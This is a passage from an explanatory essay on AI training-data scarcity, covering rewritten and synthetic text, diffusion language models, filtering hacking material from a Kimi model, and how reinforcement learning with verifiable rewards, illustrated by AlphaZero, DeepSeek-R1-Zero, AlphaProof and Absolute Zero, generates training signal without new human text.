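A developer can also have another model rewrite a page, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers, instead of showing a network the same page again. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, and fitted the same formula to the results. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting was clearly better than repetition for networks below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. The ceiling for rewriting falls much faster with network size than the ceiling for repetition. At 600 million parameters, it is about 0.7, compared with 4.0 for repetition. If the formula holds for larger networks, rewriting is nearly worthless from 7 billion parameters upwards.

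Other results are much more favourable. Qin and colleagues cite a study by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, in which rewritten web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and one by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, which found a five- to tenfold speed-up when about 30% of the training text was rewritten. These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, because cleaner, denser pages can help a developer reach a given loss sooner without raising the limit on what the original pages can teach.

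The choice of rewriting model probably matters as well. The rewriter, with 1.7 billion parameters, has learned from far more text than the small networks in these experiments saw, so the rewritten pages must contain some of its extra knowledge. A tiny network can benefit from that knowledge, but a network 40 times the size of the rewriter has little to learn from it and may pick up its mistakes. Qin and colleagues tried only this one rewriter, so their ceiling may not apply to a company that uses its best model. They also left rewriting out of their compute figures, and rewriting with a leading model would take considerable compute.

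Models can write plenty of text. According to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models alone were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, their output becomes more uniform and less like what people write. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, so model-written text can stretch the human supply without fully replacing it. Villalobos and colleagues saw more promise in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check what the model has written.

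### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models may tolerate much more repetition of their training text than ordinary language models. An ordinary model always predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass through a page trains it on the same predictions. A diffusion model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same page gives the model new predictions to learn from.

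Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that repeated text stayed nearly as useful as fresh text for up to about 100 passes in a diffusion model, compared with about four in an ordinary one. However, diffusion models learn more slowly from fresh text and overtake ordinary models only when compute is plentiful relative to the amount of text. The random gaps in their training text also act as a kind of regularisation, so part of their advantage might disappear against an ordinary model trained with the heavy weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend.

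This is one case where changing a model's design could ease a data shortage. Most leading models still predict one token after another. To switch, their developers would have to give up some efficiency now for a benefit that grows as text becomes scarcer.

### What happens when a developer removes one subject

Companies rarely reveal how much a particular body of training data contributes to what their models can do. Moonshot did so in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Worried about misuse, the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model succeeded 81.0% of the time on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.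 The Next Web reported that the model's predecessor scored 33%.

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points by which the unfiltered version had improved on the predecessor. Most of the gain in hacking ability must therefore have come from something else, such as a better general grasp of programming, which Moonshot had tried to preserve when it removed the material.

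It is hard to tell how far this bears on a general shortage of text, because Moonshot's figures don't show how much it removed or how much the filter missed. Press accounts also differ on which training data it filtered. The Indian Express refers to the whole training corpus, while The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions only reinforcement learning and mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen text. If the narrower account is right, the model could still have been trained on a great deal of text about hacking during the first and largest stage of pretraining.

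Moonshot also removed the text and the reinforcement learning tasks together, so the two scores don't show how much of the lost ability came from reading and how much from practice. A model that practises breaking into software in a test environment can learn from whether its attempts succeed, even without reading anything more on the subject.

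## How reinforcement learning makes training signal without new human text

The most ambitious answer to the shortage of text is to have models practice and learn from whether their own attempts succeed. If a model can learn this way, it can produce its own training material, and the amount depends on computing power instead of how much people write.

### The claim and the people who make it

The best-known statement of the claim is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, AI developers have used up most of the high-quality human text or soon will, and that progress from imitating people is slowing. OpenAI's pretraining losses were indeed flat at the time, although they began to fall again in 2026. Silver and Sutton also argue that, even without a shortage, a model can't get new theorems or scientific breakthroughs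 by imitating existing text, because by definition they aren't in it.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes replacing human data with experience, which is data that an AI system generates by acting and observing the results. Text written by a model doesn't automatically count. The paper argues that a fixed method of generating data soon becomes too easy for an improving model, so the data has to come from the current version of the model. Its example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more.

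Silver has since founded the company Ineffable Intelligence to pursue a stronger version of the idea. He considers language models limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes his plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company is worth $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Silver founded the company and Sequoia has invested in it, so neither is a neutral judge.

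The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix* reports that Sutton, who has also started a laboratory, called the industry's use of synthetic data "a big mistake" in August 2026. He objects that nobody can synthesise other people's minds and that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. The Next Web points out that these objections are weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

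Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in subjects where answers can be checked. It starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and its supporters argue that such a model can keep improving at checkable tasks without more human text.

### One round of training

Suppose the training software takes a prompt, "What is 17 × 24?", from a stored set of problems. The model attempts it eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. One attempt might split 24 into 20 and 4, add 340 and 68, and get 408. Another might add incorrectly and get 398. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, is called a rollout.

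A program called the verifier then scores every rollout. Here it compares the final answer with 408 and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task it would run the model's code on a set of tests, and for a formal proof it would use a proof checker. In the simplest form of RLVR, the verifier scores only the result, not the reasoning.

Next, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful rollouts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the others in its group, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

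The software then takes new problems and repeats the process with the updated model. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, generated 64 rollouts for each, and updated the model once after every batch.

DeepSeek also tested whether fresh rollouts matter. It trained a small model to imitate correct answers, which came from the model as it was before training in one version and from the current model in the other. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh answers later did better. This supports Silver and Sutton's point that a fixed source of data falls behind, at least for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics tests.

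### The group-relative advantage

GRPO turns the verifier's marks into a number called the advantage, which determines how strongly each rollout affects the model:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's mark, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the marks in its group. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages of the two successes total about +3.46 and those of the six failures about −3.46, so the group's advantages sum to zero.

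Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by seven instead of eight, giving advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, but within a single group it only makes the whole update slightly smaller.

For marks of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction of rollouts that succeed, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows. If that fraction is q, a success has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and a failure has −√(q/(1 − q)). For a group of eight, this gives:

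| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect, and so does a rare failure on a problem that the model usually solves.

The software applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. For each token, it moves the parameters in the direction that would raise the token's probability, by an amount proportional to the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction. *DeepSeekMath* points out that training on human-written answers follows the same formula, except that every token has a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning instead uses text generated by the model, with weights calculated from the marks that text receives.

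Giving every token the same advantage is crude, because if a successful rollout contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. But pointless steps also appear in failed rollouts, where the update makes them less likely, so over many problems these effects roughly cancel. Helpful steps appear more often in successes, so the model gradually uses them more. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step separately, which gives more precise guidance but needs a scorer that can judge unfinished work.

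To avoid changing the model too much, GRPO limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in one round and adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of a reference copy.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight rollouts fail, every mark is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the group teaches the model nothing about the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so the software sets a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero.)

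A model with a success rate of p on a problem fails all eight times with probability (1 − p)⁸. At a success rate of 1%, this is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The next table gives the share of groups without any signal, because the rollouts either all failed or all succeeded:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
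| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

Larger groups waste fewer problems, but they don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed for each success, which is 100 at a 1% success rate.

Learning therefore speeds up as the model starts to solve more problems. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of useful groups of eight rises from 8% to 57%. Learning slows down again as the model masters the problems, and it eventually learns nothing more from a fixed set. To avoid this, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, discarded groups with identical marks and made the problems harder once the model got 90% of the hardest ones right.

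If the success rate is exactly zero, no number of rollouts will produce a signal. A network with random parameters has a success rate of practically zero. With Microsoft's vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, the chance that it produces one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁵³. Pretraining on human text raises that chance enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

Early successes are easier to get in board games. Silver's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so whenever one side won, the program had both a success and a failure to learn from, even if it played terribly. A program attempting mathematics problems has no opponent, so it can fail every time. Ineffable Intelligence will therefore need another source of early successes if it does without pretraining. Sequoia describes a system that starts with elementary motor skills in "a world built to teach it", which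 suggests that Ineffable plans to begin with tasks easy enough for an untrained network.

### Where the new information comes from

A model can learn from text it wrote itself because the verifier's marks add new information. Before the verifier runs, the model has several ways of attempting 17 × 24, and the successful ones have a combined probability of 25%. The marks show which attempts worked, and the update shifts probability towards them.

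This does not work for every kind of knowledge. Enough computation can find and confirm the product of 17 and 24 because it follows from the rules of arithmetic, but the date of an obscure treaty can't be worked out from the question. A model could guess dates until a verifier accepted one, but a person would first have to give the verifier the correct date. Experiments can supply facts that nobody has written down, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from measurements of the physical world, such as carbon dioxide levels.

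Training a model on its own output without marking it is very different. It amounts to giving every rollout the same mark, and the expected update is then zero. If P(y) is the model's probability of producing the text y, training on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇log P(y). The average over everything the model might write is

Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model already produces each answer as often as its own probabilities imply, so on average its output gives it no reason to change.

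Any sample still differs from the average by chance. An answer with a probability of 1% may not appear in the sample, and training on that sample makes the answer even less likely. Over many generations, such errors can accumulate and cause the loss of variety described earlier, known as model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, cited by The Next Web, found no collapse when model-written text was added to human text instead of replacing it. In that case, the human text helps prevent collapse. The verifier in RLVR has a similar role because it gives the model information from outside itself, though only about whether an answer is right.

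This process replaces human writing with computation. One pass through DeepSeek's 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts each, produces 9.2 million rollouts. At DeepSeek's limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout, that is up to 9.4 billion tokens, none written by a person. Generating a token adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six for training on it, so each one takes about a third more computation than a token of human text in pretraining. Most of the computation goes to failed rollouts, however. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has to generate about 100,000 tokens for each successful rollout of 1,000 tokens.

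Rollouts can therefore also become scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) distinguishes a shortage of human supervision from a shortage of the model's own experience, which depends on how many rollouts a developer has the computing power to run and how long they are. Many of the methods in the survey save computation by predicting which prompts will give no signal and skipping them.

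### Why checking has to be easier than solving

RLVR is most useful when a simple program can check that an answer is correct but could not have found the answer itself. A verifier would add little if it were no better at judging answers than the model was at producing them.

A program can make and check Sudoku puzzles without being able to solve them. It makes a puzzle by filling a grid correctly and hiding some of the numbers, and it checks an answer by confirming that every row, column and block contains each number once. Zeng and colleagues used Sudoku in *RLVE*, along with integration problems in which the program differentiates a function and asks the model to integrate the result. Integration often takes some ingenuity, but the program only has to differentiate, which follows fixed rules.

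Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. In another of their tasks, the model gets a map of points joined by one-way links and has to find a route that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points, a program can check a proposed route by confirming that no point repeats and looking up 19 links. Trying every possible order could mean checking 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, but no known method is fast for every large map.

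RLVR could take a model beyond its human teachers because a verifier can reward a solution that nobody has found before, whereas imitation requires somebody to have already solved the problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore see long-term potential in training models on problems too complex for people to solve easily.

Many RLVR tasks don't have this property. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the model sorts a list of numbers by reasoning alone, and the verifier compares its answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program. The program already solves the problem, so the purpose is to teach the model to reason carefully. With 17 × 24, the verifier just looks up a stored answer. Training on problems like these can make a model more reliable, and it may then use the same skills on unsolved problems, but the training contains no new solutions.

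### What people still supply

RLVR avoids part of the data limit because a developer no longer needs a human solution for every problem. But people still supply the base model's training text, most of the problems and the verifier. Silver and Sutton write that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of autonomous learning.

Human text gives the base model its language, its knowledge of the subject and its starting success rate. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek began reinforcement learning with a model that had also trained on worked solutions after pretraining. Sutton tends to treat imitation and learning from experience as alternatives. Dwarkesh Patel, in *thoughts on sutton*, replies that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it. For language models, the arithmetic of success rates supports Patel. If better pretraining raises the success rate on hard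 problems from 0.1% to 1%, reinforcement learning needs only a tenth as many rollouts for each success. A shortage of human text could therefore slow reinforcement learning too, by leaving more problems too hard for the model to learn from.

The problems also come from people, either directly or through programs that people write. DeepSeek took its questions from the data it had already used to train the model on worked solutions. Zeng and colleagues' programs can generate unlimited problems, but the researchers built all 400 environments (each a task with its setting and verifier) by hand. The Next Web reports another objection to synthetic data: somebody has to decide what to generate, which brings back the human judgement that *The Bitter Lesson* warned against. Choosing RLVR problems requires the same judgement. If a developer collects only competition mathematics, the model will practise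 only that, and its own experience can't correct the choice.

Finally, someone has to write a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The rules of Sudoku fit into a few lines of code. For school mathematics, the program needs an answer key and a way to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. DeepSeek's scorer in *DeepSeekMath* was a neural network trained on judgements of whether answers were correct, so it could make mistakes that a simple rule would not. Software tests are harder to write well, because code can pass every test and still fail in a case that the tests leave out. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether a legal argument is persuasive or a novel is good, so developers have to rely on human judges or on models trained to imitate them.

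## Cases in which reinforcement learning replaced human data

People supply a language model with pretraining text, worked solutions, and questions with known answers. Supporters of reinforcement learning usually cite cases in which a model learned without some of this material but still used the rest. Only game-playing programs have learned with almost none of it.

### Human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, initially learned from databases of human games (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

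AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of the game. Its network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search explored possible continuations, using the network to decide which were worth exploring. Looking ahead usually gives a better move than the network's first guess, so the search could act as the network's teacher. The training software adjusted the parameters to reduce

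l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's, so the second term pushes the network's probabilities towards the search's. The last term penalises large parameters, much as weight decay does. AlphaZero therefore got feedback on every move, whereas simple RLVR gives one reward for a whole rollout.

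AlphaZero's training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. During self-play, it found the 12 most common human chess openings without having seen a human game.

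The program relied heavily on the rules of the game, which determined which moves were legal, what position followed each move, and who had won. It could try out billions of moves with no risk and no error in the simulation. A business negotiation or a medical treatment has no such rulebook. Even a mathematics problem written in English has only part of one, because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key but can't check whether each step is valid.

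### Worked solutions

For a language model, the closest equivalent of games played by humans is worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, without them, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek suspected that imitating human solutions would hold the model back, since people often leave out the steps where they check their work or change their minds.

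R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to revisit earlier steps without being shown how. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

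DeepSeek still needed questions with reliable answers. It lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Most came from exams, competitions and the web, and programs generated some of the logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them.

The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this training lets the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their reasoning, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately. Judging by the average lengths DeepSeek gives, the reinforcement learning questions in mathematics, science and logic contain about 13 million tokens,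 roughly a millionth of the pretraining text. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can skip worked solutions in the last stage of training, but not that it can use less text in pretraining.

R1-Zero was also hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was difficult to read. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of reasoning that human annotators had helped to rewrite in a more natural style, followed by more reinforcement learning and training on other kinds of text. The final model scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, and did slightly worse on difficult science questions. But its score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. DeepSeek changed several things at once, so the gains can't all be attributed to the human-edited examples, but the gains were largest in the areas where a simple checker is least useful.

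Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could check its proofs because it wrote them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean gives a program nearly everything that the rules of chess gave AlphaZero. In Lean, a position is a list of what the proof has established and what remains to be shown, and a move is a command, called a tactic, that changes the list. Lean rejects invalid moves and confirms when nothing is left to prove.

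Training a system to prove theorems in Lean still requires a supply of problems. Every chess game starts from the same position, but a mathematician has to state each theorem separately, and few people write theorems in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Google's Gemini model translate them into Lean. To get the model started, experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model produced many translations of each problem, for a total of about 80 million Lean statements.

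Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the system translated 60% correctly on the first try. But a mistranslated problem was still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof searched for a proof using a method like AlphaZero's, Lean checked the result, and the network trained on the successful steps. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, compared with 80,000 for the main stage of reinforcement learning.

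At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Experts translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof then spent two to three days training on variants of that problem, far more time than the contestants had.

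AlphaProof relied on human data throughout. Its network first trained for roughly 50 passes over about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's public library. During reinforcement learning, 10% of its training examples still came from those human proofs. AlphaProof is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can build on human data than that it can replace it.

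### Questions and answers

A developer might also be able to remove most of the questions, since they are such a small part of the data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem, repeated 128 times in each batch. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

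Another problem, which asks for the speed of the wind given the pressure on a sail, worked almost as well. The base model could already do nearly all of it and usually answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key. The researchers had picked the problem by first training on all 1,209 problems and looking for those on which the model's success rate varied most, so the experiment as a whole used more than one example. However, nearly any problem that the model could sometimes solve gave a large improvement, so this selection matters less than it might seem.

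A single problem contains very little mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues' other experiments show where:

| What the model received | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| The wind problem and its solution in the prompt, with no training | 59.0% |
| Training on the wind problem, rewarding any answer in the right format | 65.4% |
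| Training on the wind problem, rewarding the expected answer | 72.8% |
| Training on 1,209 problems, rewarding correct answers | 73.6% |

Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses. Rewarding it for doing so, whether or not the answer was right, produced about 80% of the gain. The correct answer seems to have taught it something more, because the other 7.4 points of the gain remained. Two other Qwen models also gained a lot from training on the wind problem: Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 79.2%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.2% to 43.6%. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, rose only from 40.8% to 45.8% with the wind problem, and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

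*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects works better still. No single problem could teach that much science, so the knowledge must already have been in the base model. Yu and colleagues classify both studies as data compression, which is a better description than learning without data. The compression also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues generated 1,024 rollouts on the same question at every step, or about two million over the longest runs.

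*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed even the single question. Its model writes its own programming tasks, solves them, and trains on both activities. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. In one kind of task, the model predicts the output from the program and the input. In another, it looks for an input that would make the program produce a given output. In a third, it writes the program from several inputs and outputs.

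The second kind is much easier to check than to solve, because Python can run a program forwards in an instant, but working backwards to an input may take a lot of reasoning. The model can therefore set itself problems it can't yet solve.

The researchers also reward the model for writing tasks of suitable difficulty. If r is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for writing it is 1 − r, except that a task the model never solves gets no reward. The reward is 0.875 for a task that the model solves once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one it solves seven times, and zero for one it always solves. Hard but possible tasks therefore get the highest reward, and a rare success on such a task also has the largest effect on training.

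The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. After training, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code averaged 50.4% on tests of programming and mathematics, up from 40.2%. The best comparable model trained on human-written questions used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6%. The 1.8-point lead is small, given that some of the tests have only 30 questions and one more correct answer on one of these would raise the average by almost 0.3 points. Three of the four models trained on human mathematics questions were also still better at mathematics, averaging 41.6% to 45.8% against 39.1% for the model trained without them.

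"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The base model had already learned to program from human code, and the size of the improvement depended heavily on the base model's ability. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker, improved by only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human questions. People also chose the three kinds of task and wrote the instructions for producing them.

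Programming suits this method because Python can supply the answers. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach that also covers medicine, law and finance. A person defines the task in writing, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the definition into questions using passages from a library such as Wikipedia. GPT-4o also answers each question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. GPT-4o then writes harder versions of the questions that the model in training can solve and easier versions of those it can't. The final set has 500 questions, chosen mainly from those that the model solves only occasionally.

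On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this training raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 62.5% to 91.7%. Training on 500 human-written problems gave 91.2%, and training on all 7,473 gave 92.1%. Adding 100 human demonstrations to the synthetic method raised its score by only 0.4 points, to 92.1%. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading, the demonstrations added 1.6 points, but the full human training set still did better, with 58.1% against 55.0%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the demonstrations added 2.6 points. That could be noise, because the full human set did slightly worse than the synthetic questions alone.

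Guo and colleagues' method replaces human question-writers with a model that learned from human text. The trained model doesn't gain all of that model's knowledge, since it scores only 61.9% on MedQA while GPT-4o scores 91.5%. The method also works without a stronger teacher. When Qwen's own instruction-trained version wrote the questions, the new model reached 89.8% on GSM8K, a point above its teacher. The choice of base model mattered more, as reinforcement learning didn't improve Llama-3.2-3B with either human or synthetic questions. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of habits such as checking an answer and going back to correct it, so this kind of training may mainly strengthen habits that a model already has.

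### The proofs of 2026

Many of these experiments used small models and tests that people had already solved. The best models of 2026 can solve much harder problems. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

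On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

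On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so the process relied partly on an expert's judgement.

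The proofs don't show how much of the models' ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. Silver and Sutton argued that a model can't get new theorems by imitating existing text, and nobody had written these proofs for a model to copy. But a new proof can draw on a great deal of old mathematics, and a model trained on the literature may combine known ideas in a way no person has tried.

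The companies have disclosed too little to settle this. OpenAI's mathematical results came after its pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, so these models had better pretraining than their predecessors. Jakub Pachocki also gives pretraining a large share of the credit when he describes the company's method as pretraining a model and then drawing out its abilities. Dario Amodei's remarks about steady gains from reinforcement learning describe a general trend, not the model that Alpöge used. Neither company appears to have published scores for the same model before and after reinforcement learning, along with a list of the questions it trained on, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

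The use of Lean in the proofs doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed either, because a checker can also help a model that is no longer being trained. When Hubert and colleagues gave the finished AlphaProof 12 hours of computing per problem instead of two minutes, its success rate on past IMO problems rose from 33.2% to 43.7% with no change to its parameters. The extra time let it search longer, and Lean rejected the failed attempts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have gained in the same way. Leading laboratories now use reinforcement learning heavily, so it very probably contributed to both proofs, but how much is unknown.

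### How much human data each case removed

The table starts with the case that removed the most human data.

| Case | Human data removed | Human data that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | All games and advice on strategy | The rules |
| Absolute Zero | All questions and answers in reinforcement learning | Pretraining text and code, the three kinds of task |
| One training example | All but one question and answer | Pretraining text, the larger set used to choose the example |
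| Synthetic Data RL | Questions and answers written for the task | Pretraining text for two models, reference passages, a task definition |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Worked solutions | Pretraining text, about 80,000 questions, most from human sources |
| AlphaProof | Proofs for most of its training problems | Pretraining text, about a million problems, human proofs in Lean |

The middle of the order is debatable. Counting the 1,209 problems from which the single example was chosen would put that experiment below Synthetic Data RL, and counting all of GPT-4o's training data would put Synthetic Data RL lower still. AlphaZero's place at the top is clearer, because it is the only one of the six that learned without any human examples. The 2026 proofs can't be ranked until the companies say more about the training.

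Among the language-based systems, those that kept the most human data also solved the hardest problems. AlphaProof reached the level of an Olympiad medallist, while Absolute Zero's main model scored about 39% on easier mathematics. This is only weak evidence that human data explains the better results, because DeepSeek and Google DeepMind also used far more computing power than Absolute Zero.

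## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

The 2026 proofs and the smaller experiments don't settle whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities or made existing ones reliable, which researchers call elicitation. The answer determines how far reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of text. If it teaches new abilities, a developer with enough chips and checkable tasks can keep improving a model after the text runs out. If it only elicits existing ones, it can't take a model beyond the limit set by pretraining.

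### Success over many attempts

A model that solves a problem 60% of the time after training may have started at zero or at 2%. To tell these cases apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts usually looks incapable when tested once. But its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes it far more useful but barely raises its pass@256.

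Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 0.49, and that shortcut is too low on average.

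A model's average pass@1 and pass@k on a test can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while the average pass@256 drops from 99.4% to 50%.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

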